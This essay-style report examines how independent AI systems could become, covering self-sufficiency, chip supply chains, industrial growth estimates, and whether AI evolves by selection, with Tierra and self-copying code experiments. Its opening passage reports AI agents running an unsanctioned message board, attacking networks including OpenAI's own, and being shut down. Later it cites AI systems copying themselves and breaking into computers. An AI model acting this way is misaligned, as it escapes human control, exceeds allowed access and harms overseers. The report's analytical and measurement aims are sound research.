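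The attack started on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the remaining runs. The agents had set up their message board eleven days earlier. It replaced a board that OpenAI had accidentally cleared while repairing the software. That first board had begun with one agent's note on 12 May, almost ten weeks before the shutdown. OpenAI later isolated the parameters of the model that had done most of the damage. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company also paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that its largest planned runs of one kind of training were still on hold in mid-August.

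METR used AI agents that were often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the finer details are uncertain, but the scale is well established. Hundreds of agents kept up a joint project for days without a person directing it. This is strong evidence of the first kind of independence, at least under test conditions with impossible tasks and weak safeguards. The agents had little of the second kind, because they ran on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs.

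### What keeps an AI system running

A stored AI model is a file and needs no more upkeep than a photograph on a disk. A running model needs chips, electricity, pumps or fans to carry away the heat, and technicians to replace what breaks. It also depends indirectly on power stations, grids, chip factories, mines, and the ships and lorries that connect them.

If everyone left a large data centre, the chips would probably not be the first thing to fail. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Software handled almost all of them, and only three needed much manual work. About 220 involved the chips or their memory. Even if each of those had been a dead chip, which is far too pessimistic, about 9% of the chips would have failed each year, and half would still have been working after seven years.

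In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel container with 855 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for two years with nobody inside. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, a much lower rate than for similar machines on land, perhaps because the container held dry nitrogen and nobody could bump into anything. But the electricity came by cable from the shore, where people kept the grid running. A data centre that loses its grid connection usually has enough battery power for some minutes and enough diesel for one to a few days before somebody has to deliver more fuel.

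An AI system could need human labour without obeying humans, just as a city depends on farmers without taking orders from them. If it had access to money, it could rent computers and pay for repairs through ordinary contracts, and the people doing the work would not need to know who their customer was. It would still be vulnerable to a court order, a strike or a frozen bank account. AI systems could therefore escape their makers' control long before they could do without people, and assessing each possibility requires different evidence.

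### Von Neumann's machine and closure

To operate permanently without people, a machine system would have to replace all its own parts as they wore out, which comes close to reproducing itself. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. There seemed to be a logical obstacle. To copy itself, a machine needs a complete plan of itself, but the plan is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

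Von Neumann's solution has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a description of it
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which operates the other two
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

The controller first gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then gives the same description to the copier and places the duplicate inside the new machine. Because the machine uses the description once as instructions and once as an object to copy, the description does not have to describe itself, and the endless series never starts. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann reached the idea several years before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

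Von Neumann imagined the machine floating among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, such as bars, joints and switches, and did not address where they came from. Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts and inputs that a system can make. The NASA study that Farmer and Belin cited, which described a 100-tonne factory on the Moon, treated closure as the central problem. Its engineers hoped the factory could make more than 90% of its own mass from lunar soil and expected to send the rest, including complex electronics, from Earth.

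Having to import even a few per cent of each new factory can turn exponential growth into linear growth. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96% of a copy of itself, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. Going from one factory to two takes 4 tonnes, but going from 512 to 1,024 takes 2,048 tonnes. If rockets can bring only 40 tonnes a year, the system gains ten factories a year, however many it already has, and whoever runs the rockets sets the pace. If the rockets stop, no new factories get built, and the existing ones last only until a part they cannot make wears out.

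Closure by weight can therefore be misleading. The missing 4% is likely to be the parts that are hardest to make, which for an AI system are the chips it runs on.

### Chips as the hard case

The companies that design the most advanced AI chips mostly send the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, where each silicon wafer goes through many hundreds of steps over about three months. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. Manufacturers melt the silicon for wafers in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. A hurricane shut those mines down in September 2024.

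A system of AI and robots that could run TSMC's factories without staff would still have to buy the machines that print the chips. To build those machines itself, it would need the mirrors and lasers, then the tools that polish the mirrors, then the instruments that test the polish. Nearly all these tools contain chips, so the chain loops back on itself. For advanced chips, this loop runs through several continents and depends on skills that only a few thousand people have. A bacterium has the same kind of loop, the self-producing cycle that Jaeger describes, but it fits inside a single cell and can run on sugar and a few salts.

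A self-sufficient system would not necessarily need the best chips. Factories in the 1990s made useful processors with much simpler equipment, and simple tasks such as tightening a bolt with a robot arm do not require a data centre. With older chip designs, a machine economy could produce much more of what it needs, but it would use far more electricity for each calculation. It is still unknown how simple the chips could be before the AI was no longer capable enough to run the factories. Finding out would teach us more about self-sufficiency than another test of coding skill.

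### How fast could robots build more robots?

The machines that would do the physical work exist in modest numbers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024 and 542,000 new installations that year. Most are arms that repeat a programmed movement. Humanoid robots, which could in principle use tools and buildings made for people, are much rarer; the research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped in 2025. At a factory run by the Japanese company Fanuc, robots assemble other robots for up to 30 days without supervision, but people run the firms that supply the parts.

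In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimated how fast AI and robots could expand industry. They assume AI can already do all the thinking industry requires, and they describe three stages. At first AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories and robots together copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, microscopic machines might copy themselves in weeks or days.

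They expect the pace to increase because costs tend to fall by a steady proportion with each doubling of production. From past rates of learning in industry, they judge that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. A simplified calculation shows how strong this assumption is. If the first *k* doublings take a year each, the next *k* take six months each, the next *k* three months, and so on, the total time is

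*k* × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2*k* years.

With *k* between one and five, the number of robots would become infinite after two to ten years. Some physical limit must stop this growth first, and the forecast depends on which limit it is and when it takes effect. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar suggested that the limit could be energy. A factory that runs on solar panels has to collect enough energy to build the next factory, including its panels, and present-day panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

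In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast industries could grow if robots and computers replaced human workers. Binder used the US government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment each industry holds. The result is the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. This is called the von Neumann growth rate, after von Neumann's separate work on economics.

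Suppose an economy has one industry, in which $100 worth of equipment can make $110 worth of similar equipment in a year while $10 of the original wears out. The stock of equipment then doubles in a year. Today's economy could not use that much new equipment because it would not have enough workers to operate it. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. The labor limit disappears once factories can make their own workers. In an economy with many industries, growth also depends on those that take longest to repay their cost, since extra robots are useless without electricity.

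Binder's answer is a doubling about once a year. It is fairly stable under different assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None (2017 methods, all output reinvested) | About 1 year |
| Delays for construction included | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output goes to people | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Production methods adapt to robots | 4 to 8 months |

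The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, part of the same research. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the growth rate would change little, because they are a small part of total output.

Starting from today's economy would be slower. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two the second, while robots go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Robots building more robots could not increase their numbers that fast on their own. Even if the 13,000 humanoids of 2025 doubled every year, there would be about 13 million after ten years and 850 million after sixteen. Binder's forecast relies on existing factories, with their human workers, first switching to making robots.

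Robot prices look like less of an obstacle than they did. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced someone who costs $30 an hour, matched a person's speed and worked day and night with almost no stops. Not counting repairs, a robot working at half that speed for half those hours would take 24 weeks, which would still be quick for an industrial machine.

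Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the first instalment of Binder's research, objected that four hours of battery storage is far too little for a reliable supply of solar power. Another objection concerned the claim that there is not enough oil for an economy ten times the present size. The reply was that companies already make oil from coal or natural gas commercially. Binder's later article likewise expects coal and gas to last much longer than cheap oil. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum sharing Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the calculations show such an explosion is possible but are very little evidence of how likely it is.

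That seems right, and closure explains why. An input-output table records how many dollars of machinery an industry uses, on the assumption that the economy knows how to make it. If robots could do everything in chipmaking except polish the mirrors, the gap would hardly show in the table, but production would depend on the people who polish them. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and output could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This works for jobs that most people can learn, but much less well for skills that take decades to acquire.

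Economists who have studied the effect of AI automation on growth agree more about its direction than about its likelihood. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, but that automating research alone might not. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

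All these estimates assume AI that can do any job a person can do, including physical ones, but present systems have progressed more in desk work than in physical work. Researchers now use AI heavily, but it helps them less with laboratory experiments, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall (2026) describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The doubling times are best read as limits on what could happen after full automation, and they don't show when or whether it will arrive.

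### What to measure

Both kinds of independence come in degrees, and several figures already exist that could show them rising:

| Measure | Recent value |
|---|---|
| Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 46% at OpenAI, October 2026 |
| Code changes that agents handle from start to finish | 11.9% at Google DeepMind, September 2026 |
| Time from the first unsanctioned message between agents to the shutdown | Almost ten weeks at OpenAI, May to July 2026 |
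| Time a robot factory can run without supervision | Up to 30 days at Fanuc, with parts from outside |
| Time a sealed data centre has run | About two years, with electricity from the shore |
| Advanced chips made with no human labour anywhere in the chain | None |

The share of decisions that AI systems make without review is probably the most useful single measure of the first kind, but it is easy to misread when reviewers are short of time. Infobae reports that in October the typical OpenAI researcher had agents doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day. Someone who spent eight hours a day only checking that work would have about 85 minutes for each agent-day. Under that pressure review can become a formality, so companies should also record how often reviewers change or reject what agents have done. If that rate falls, the agents may have become more reliable or the reviewers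 may have stopped looking, and companies could plant a few errors to find out which.

For the second kind, the equivalent measure is how long a system could run if all human labour stopped. An operator could start by testing one site, cutting its grid connection, keeping staff out and allowing it only its own solar panels, batteries and repair robots. The test would show how many days the site ran and which part failed first. Repeating the exercise on paper for a chip factory, and then for its suppliers' factories, would show which missing skills or materials limit closure.

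## Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

A machine need not be self-sufficient to evolve. Maize cannot scatter its own seeds and would soon die out without farmers, yet it has evolved in their fields for about 9,000 years. Natural selection requires only Lewontin's three conditions of variation, heredity and differential reproduction. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that these conditions do not specify where new variants come from or why some reproduce more. A population would still meet the conditions if a breeder designed every variant and chose every parent. AI systems could therefore evolve by natural selection in this minimal sense, yet do so very differently from wild animals.

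### Four things that might evolve

People copy and change several parts of an AI system separately. A model's weights are the parameters set during training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. An agent program is the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools, a memory and a way of working through a task. A product line is a series of commercial releases, such as OpenAI's GPT models.

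| Unit | Material copied | Source of variation | What the next version inherits | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A file of numbers | Further training, compression, merging with other models | Most of what the parent learned | Developers and users who choose which model to adapt |
| System prompts | A text | Rewriting by people or by a language model | Whatever the editor keeps | The prompt's author, or an automatic test |
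| Agent programs | Code and prompts | Edits by programmers or by the agent itself | All the code that nobody edits | Programmers, users and standard test tasks |
| Product lines | Designs, data, code and know-how | New designs and new training runs | Some of each, often without the old weights | Customers, managers and regulators |

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, observes that a model that copies its own weight file reproduces but cannot evolve, because every copy is identical. If two different files are in circulation, users can still favour one, but this selection ends once that file has replaced the other, because exact copying produces no new variants.

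New variants of an AI model appear when somebody trains a copy further, which developers call fine-tuning. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, thirteen were compressed versions of the original and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. So open models descend from one another with changes, and some leave many more descendants than others.

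It is less clear that AI systems supply the variation themselves. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that selection is routine in AI but that heritable variation does not arise naturally, because a single large model cannot generate variants of itself. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more Darwinian view, treating each trained model as one organism in a population, and fine-tuning and next-generation training as its reproduction. The two views are compatible, since developers can provide the variation that a single model cannot. On the second view, a single training run is development, like the growth of an embryo, because the parameters change enormously but no population of models is competing to leave copies.

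System prompts meet the conditions for natural selection more easily. A language model can rewrite a prompt in several ways, a test can score the results, and the best versions can be rewritten in the next round. It is harder to decide what counts as offspring, but a prompt's fitness depends on how many later prompts descend from it. The conversations it opens, even a million a day, are not offspring because they end without passing anything on.

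The clearest case among agent programs is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code. Agents that do well on programming tasks are more likely to become parents, and changes to their code are inherited because each new version starts from its parent's code.

Product lines are the weakest candidate. A company, not GPT-4, made GPT-5, and it could borrow ideas from its competitors. Boudry and Friederich accept that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions, since new products descend from older ones and customers decide which survive. But a product line that lasts for years and gains customers has grown without obviously reproducing. Boudry and Friederich class empires, which also grow at different rates without clear acts of reproduction, as a marginal case of evolution. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* would make product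 lines better candidates, because on its account persisting can be enough.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

One short rule describes how selection changes a population. Let *x* be the share of the population that carries a variant, and let *w* be its relative fitness, the number of copies it leaves for each copy that its rival leaves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses the standard form, in which a variant's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the population. With two variants this gives

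*x*′ = *wx* / (*wx* + 1 − *x*).

Dividing by the rival's new share, (1 − *x*) / (*wx* + 1 − *x*), removes the average and leaves

*x*′ / (1 − *x*′) = *w* × *x* / (1 − *x*).

Each generation therefore multiplies the variant's odds by *w*. Suppose users copy one version of an agent program 5% more often than the other, and it starts at 1% of the population, or odds of 1 to 99. It passes 50% when 1.05^*t* exceeds 99, where *t* is the number of generations. Since ln 99 / ln 1.05 is about 94.2, this happens in the 95th generation. That takes less than two years at one generation a week, but almost 2,400 years at 25 years per generation, roughly the human figure.

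The time depends much more on the size of the advantage than on how rare the variant is at first. If the advantage is 1% instead of 5%, the same change takes 462 generations. If the advantage stays at 5% but the variant's starting share is one in a million, the change takes 284 generations, only three times as long even though the variant starts 10,000 times rarer.

How long selection takes also depends on the unit being selected. An automatic search over prompts may finish a generation in minutes, but a company that releases a major model every six months would need over 47 years for 95 generations. By then the advantage would probably have changed many times.

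The rule does not account for chance. If the number of copies each individual makes varies randomly around its average, as in simple biological models, a new variant with a 5% advantage that starts as a single copy dies out about nine times in ten. Selection becomes reliable only once the variant has enough copies for these random differences to average out.

It also assumes perfect heredity. If one copy in 21 loses the useful feature, the advantage disappears, because 1.05 × 20/21 = 1. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) makes the general point that a population needs variation to change, but too much variation prevents changes from accumulating. On Hugging Face, parent and child models have different licences in 15% of cases. If a rare feature disappeared from copies at that rate and never came back, it would need a copying advantage of about 18% just to hold its share. DNA is far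 more stable. According to Boudry and Friederich, plant and animal cells generally make no more than one lasting error per ten billion letters copied.

### Differences from biological evolution

AI models normally inherit acquired traits, as Farmer and Belin expected of artificial organisms. A fine-tuned model starts with everything in its parent's weights, including whatever the parent learned in its last round of training, whereas a child whose mother speaks French still has to learn it. But this applies only to learning stored in the copied file. What an agent works out during a session is lost unless somebody saves it, and a successor that learns only from its parent's answers inherits much less. A small model that Hintze trained this way for about two days recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on standard tests.

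The second difference is that someone can design the variants. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* describes this as a way to avoid waiting for useful random mutations. Lo and Zhao quantify both advantages in their model of adaptation after a change in the environment. In their example, an action's success rate rises from 40% to 60%, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in a way that suits the change.

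Under natural selection alone, the odds of the better-adapted lineage are multiplied by 1.5 when that action succeeds and divided by 1.5 when it fails. Because the action succeeds more often than it fails, the odds grow by about 8% in a typical generation. The population needs about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of its lost growth.

Inherited learning reduces this to 22 generations if the poorly adapted individuals close a tenth of the remaining gap each time. After 22 generations, about 10% of the original gap remains (0.9²² = 0.098), and since the lost growth depends roughly on the square of the gap, about 1% of the loss remains. In the agent-directed version, each generation also produces one variant of itself, which closes a random share of the gap, up to half, before learning begins. This reduces the time to 6.2 generations. Trying ten variants and keeping the best reduces it only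 to 3.9.

These figures depend on generous assumptions. Every variant moves in the right direction, whereas a careless edit to real code often breaks it. In this example, selection alone is also faster in the long run if learning closes less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation.

Design also allows larger changes between generations. Harris notes that mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an advanced AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore models AI evolution as an endlessly branching tree of programs in which no lineage returns to an earlier program. In this model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but not which descendants a program designs.

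Fitness does not necessarily increase in this model, because a program can be very fit and still design poor successors. Suppose one lineage triples in its first generation and then stops growing, while another doubles every generation. After three generations, the first has three copies for each original and the second has eight. Long-run success depends on how good a program's descendants are at producing successful descendants of their own.

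Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has a fixed minimum chance of starting a lineage that keeps copying it exactly. If programs only made exact copies, evolution would stop, but occasional exact copies preserve the gains a lineage has already made.

The third difference is that AI systems can easily take parts from unrelated lineages. A programmer can move a memory module or a paragraph of instructions into an unrelated system in an afternoon. Bacteria also exchange genes between species, but animals rarely do. Weights are harder to combine. Laufer and colleagues found that merged models, which have two or more parents, were considerably rarer than other kinds of offspring.

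Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as these exchanges mix lineages. That seems right for whole systems, but less so for their parts. Genes for antibiotic resistance pass between species of bacteria, and antibiotics still select for them. If thousands of agent programs adopt the same memory module, the module may be what evolves, and a researcher who tracked only whole agents would miss it.

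### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

These differences do not make AI evolution un-Darwinian, but they do make it an unusual case. Boudry and Friederich describe such cases with an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 2009 that evolving populations occupy a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space is a feature that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree:

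- how faithfully it copies
- whether small changes in design produce small changes in success
- whether success depends on a variant's own features or on luck
- whether only some parts reproduce, as eggs and sperm do in animals

A population of wild mice is a typical case of Darwinian evolution on most of these dimensions. Slime moulds are less typical because they have no clear division between the cells that reproduce and the rest. Most computer viruses are also less typical because they copy themselves without mutating. Boudry and Friederich add two dimensions that matter for AI: how much inheritance comes from parents rather than from elsewhere in the population, and how far intelligent agents direct the process.

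Present AI systems meet some conditions for evolution by natural selection better than others. Digital copying makes very few errors, so almost all useful variation has to come from deliberate changes. Random changes to program code usually break the program, while small changes to a model's weights often have small effects. A model's success depends partly on its own abilities and partly on its maker's reputation. AI differs most from wild populations in being intelligently directed, since people or AI systems propose most of the changes and people do most of the selecting.

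Boudry and Friederich use this framework to challenge a 2023 argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that AI meets Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection will therefore tend to make it selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds are gentle because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. The example shows that the three conditions alone do not predict which traits will spread, though it does not settle whether evolved AI would be dangerous. A weakness of the framework is that there is no agreed way to weigh its dimensions, so two people can accept all the facts about a system and still disagree about how Darwinian it is.

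### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeding, in which breeders set the criteria of success and decide what to copy, from an ecosystem, in which nobody has that control. Boudry and Friederich had earlier made nearly the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI, and they consider an animal domesticated when people control its breeding.

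People can control the criteria for selection without controlling copying. Most house cats choose their own mates, so Boudry and Friederich treat their domestication as incomplete, even though people feed them and keep the ones they like. Similarly, users choose open models for their own purposes, but the company that released the weights cannot recall them or prevent anyone from making another copy. Researchers control copying but not the criteria when they let programs compete freely inside a computer that they can switch off at any time.

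The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent writes its own variants, is a borderline case. Müller and colleagues think that such systems are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people wrote the programming tests that decide which agents reproduce, and that no agent copies itself outside the experiment. Boudry's argument is stronger, because people still control the selection even when the agent produces the variation.

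But breeders who control selection may still not get what they want. Müller and colleagues object that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The breeders would usually approve the model and copy the flaw, exerting no selection against it even though they control all reproduction.

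An ecosystem would need AI systems that reproduce without permission. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. But exact copies are not enough for evolution, as Hintze explains. An escaped agent would also have to change its copies, for instance by fine-tuning them or editing their code, and pass the changes on. Hintze calls the fine-tuning "Lamarckian self-modification" and did not test it.

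### Many breeders or blind selection?

The main disagreement is about open models and agent programs, which thousands of people already copy and modify with nobody in charge. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, write that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because copying takes few resources and many users, hobbyists and competitors determine what succeeds. Boudry answers that farming was always like this. Nobody centrally planned medieval wheat varieties or dog breeds. Thousands of people made their own choices, often without thinking of them as breeding, and because their aims differed, they produced terriers and sheepdogs rather than one kind of dog. On this view, AI is less likely to develop in a single direction when many people do the selecting.

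The Hugging Face records are partial evidence against the last step of Boudry's argument. Two models with the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, so separate developers tend to make similar changes. Laufer and colleagues also found a single ordering of licence types that fits 84% of the changes from one type to another, whereas random changes would fit only about half. A similar ordering of the tasks that models perform fits 95% of the changes. Models also tend to keep English and lose support for other languages. There are many breeders, but their aims do not seem to differ much on these points.

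The evidence is limited because it comes from labels and descriptions rather than the models' behavior. Common software also fills in some of these labels and descriptions automatically, which would make sibling models look more alike. The evidence doesn't show whether users are making models more or less obedient.

The same records show that individual choices can have results that nobody planned. A derived model's descriptive page is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have a page that includes a notice of automatic generation. Each developer saves a little time, and the documentation gets worse from one generation to the next. Licences also tend to become more permissive, sometimes in breach of the original terms, which is not what the companies that wrote them intended. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for this sort of breeding, in which people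 kept the animals they liked best and gradually changed the breed without meaning to.

It is not certain, though, that selection of any kind caused these trends. An equation that the American scientist George Price published in the early 1970s, and that Harris uses, separates two reasons why the average of a trait *z* can change:

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average difference between offspring and parent.

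Here *f* is fitness, *f̄* is its average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The first term is the change due to selection. The second is the average change during copying, with more weight given to parents with more offspring.

Suppose half of a population of models supports only English and the other half is multilingual. If users copy the English-only models 1.5 times as often as the multilingual ones and change nothing, selection alone raises the English-only share to 60%. The share also rises to 60%, without any selection, if users copy all the models equally often but remove every language except English from one in five copies of the multilingual ones.

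Laufer and colleagues measured their trends by comparing offspring with their parents, so the trends belong to the second term. They suggest that market pressures and developers' habits explain the trends. This is plausible, but it means that developers are redesigning their copies in similar ways. To show selection, a researcher would have to check whether models with a given feature leave more descendants than otherwise similar models without it. The family trees contain much of the information needed to do this.

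On present evidence, open copying is closer to selective breeding by many people than to blind selection, because a person starts most of the copies for some purpose. Selection could become less deliberate in two ways. AI systems could begin to make and modify copies that no person has approved, the change that worries both sides. Even if no system escapes, a feature that users do not notice could spread because it makes them more likely to choose a model, for example by making its answers sound more certain than they are.

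To measure how far the second process has gone, researchers could tell some users about such a feature and see whether they still chose the models that had it. If they switched to other models, their earlier choices had been breeding with poor information, and better labels would help. For the first process, regulators would need to know what share of new copies and changes had no human approval. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, and it would be sensible to include that share.

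## What happens when programs are left to evolve?

Nobody can rerun the history of open models to see what selection would have done under other rules. But researchers can rerun evolution under different rules in small populations of computer programs, and they have tried this since the early 1990s. In some experiments, people supply only memory and processor time, and the programs copy themselves. In others, people decide beforehand what counts as success.

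### Tierra

In most simulations of evolution, the simulator copies the organisms and applies a standard of success that its author chose. The biologist Thomas Ray, then at the University of Delaware, thought this method was unproductive. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described his alternative, Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), in which programs copied themselves and their success depended on competition with each other. Tierra was a simulated computer with memory for about 60,000 instructions. Memory served as the programs' living space, and processor time as their energy.

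Ray wrote the first program by hand. It was 80 instructions long and could do nothing except copy itself, in five steps:

1. It searched the memory for one pattern that marked its own beginning and another that marked its end.
2. It subtracted one position from the other to get its length.
3. It requested a free block of memory of that length.
4. It copied itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
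5. It gave up control of the block, and the copy began to run as a separate program.

The programs took short, repeated turns on the processor. Once the memory was 80% full, with about 375 programs, a "reaper" routine began to delete them, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Tierra also flipped a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3% to 8% of the first program's copies contained a copying error.

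Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps, sometimes through a single flipped bit. The pattern 1100 marked the start of the copying routine, about halfway through the program, and 1110 marked the program's end. If a flipped bit turned 1100 into 1110, the program treated its middle as its end and produced an offspring of 45 instructions with no copying routine. This offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs run each other's code, though not write over it. When the short program searched for a copying routine, it found a neighbour's and used that. It had less to copy than its host, so it reproduced faster.

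In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray followed what came next over about a billion steps. Programs of 79 instructions evolved that resisted the parasites, and then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that overcame this resistance. Next came "hyper-parasites", whose copying routine never returned control, so a parasite that ran it spent the rest of its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours then spread through this population. Finally, 27-instruction cheats settled between these neighbours and intercepted control as they passed it to each other.

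Programs also evolved to copy themselves faster. The smallest had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. In a run of fifteen billion steps, one program evolved a technique that programmers call loop unrolling. The original loop took four steps to copy each instruction, then two more to check whether the job was finished and jump back to the start. The evolved loop copied three instructions before each check, which took 14 steps instead of 18.

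Ray designed none of these strategies, so Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can arise among programs with no intelligence. But Ray did design the world in which they succeeded. Parasites were possible because programs could run each other's code. When every program got an equal turn on the processor, short programs had the advantage. When Ray gave longer programs more time, programs grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. Someone who sets such rules has a lot of influence over what kind of program wins, even without picking the winners.

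### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs would arise from random code. Their main experiment had 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, in a language where only ten of the 256 byte values are commands. In each round, the software joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and separated the two halves. Some commands copy a byte from one place to another, so a run could change both strings. Nobody scored the strings, and none were added or removed.

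In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole population like a file, because thousands of copies of one string compress far more than random bytes do. Lucky starting strings could not explain the result, because only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because strings rewrite themselves and each other.

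Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test that could recognise a single self-copying program before it spread. They counted how many programs each method had to go through to find the first one:

| Method | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Strings run in pairs, as before | 5 million |
| New random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
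| New random strings, half of the bytes commands | 450,000 |

So running strings in pairs is not an especially good way to find a self-copying program, although the faster random search had help from people who knew that commands would be useful. Pairing matters afterwards, because without another string a self-copying program has nowhere to put its copy and cannot spread, however early it appears.

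This separates two questions that the first experiment had combined: how soon a self-copying program appears, and what happens once one exists. The timing depends largely on how rare such programs are, and natural selection among them can begin only after the first appears. They can be too rare to appear at all, as in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest self-copying program that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it was 60 bytes long. None arose by itself in billions of runs, even in a variant of the language where 25 bytes were enough. When the researchers put one in by hand, it often took over quickly.

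The 2024 experiments also bear on an old safety argument. In *Living Together*, Ray (1995) thought it highly unlikely that digital organisms could evolve on ordinary computers, because a random change to normal machine code almost always breaks it. Ray added that nobody had tested this. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have since used the instruction set of the Z80, a real chip found in 1980s home computers. Self-copying programs appeared, and better ones replaced them several times. This weakens Ray's argument, but only for 16-byte programs on a simulated chip that redirected any attempt to reach memory outside the pair. On a real computer, such an attempt would probably crash the program.

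### Programs that also had to do sums

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, took more control of selection by rewarding programs for useful work. They began with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided into 32 populations. Each population had its own formula to calculate, and the formulas ranged from easy to hard. A program that gave the right answer for three test inputs was more likely to meet another program in that round. Its chance was

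1 − 0.3 × *k*/512,

where *k* is the average number of steps it took, up to a limit of 512. A correct program that used all 512 steps had a 70% chance, one that used 51 steps had a 97% chance, and one that got an answer wrong had a 30% chance. Meeting another program was only an opportunity. A program that calculated well but could not copy itself would soon be lost when a neighbour wrote over it.

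Copying and arithmetic both evolved from random bytes, but at first they interfered with each other. The earliest self-copying programs needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of formulas solved fell as they spread. Programs that copied themselves with a single block-copy instruction then took over. They needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for arithmetic. These compact programs also took over when there were no formulas to solve, because they survived mutation better, but the formulas made the takeover much faster.

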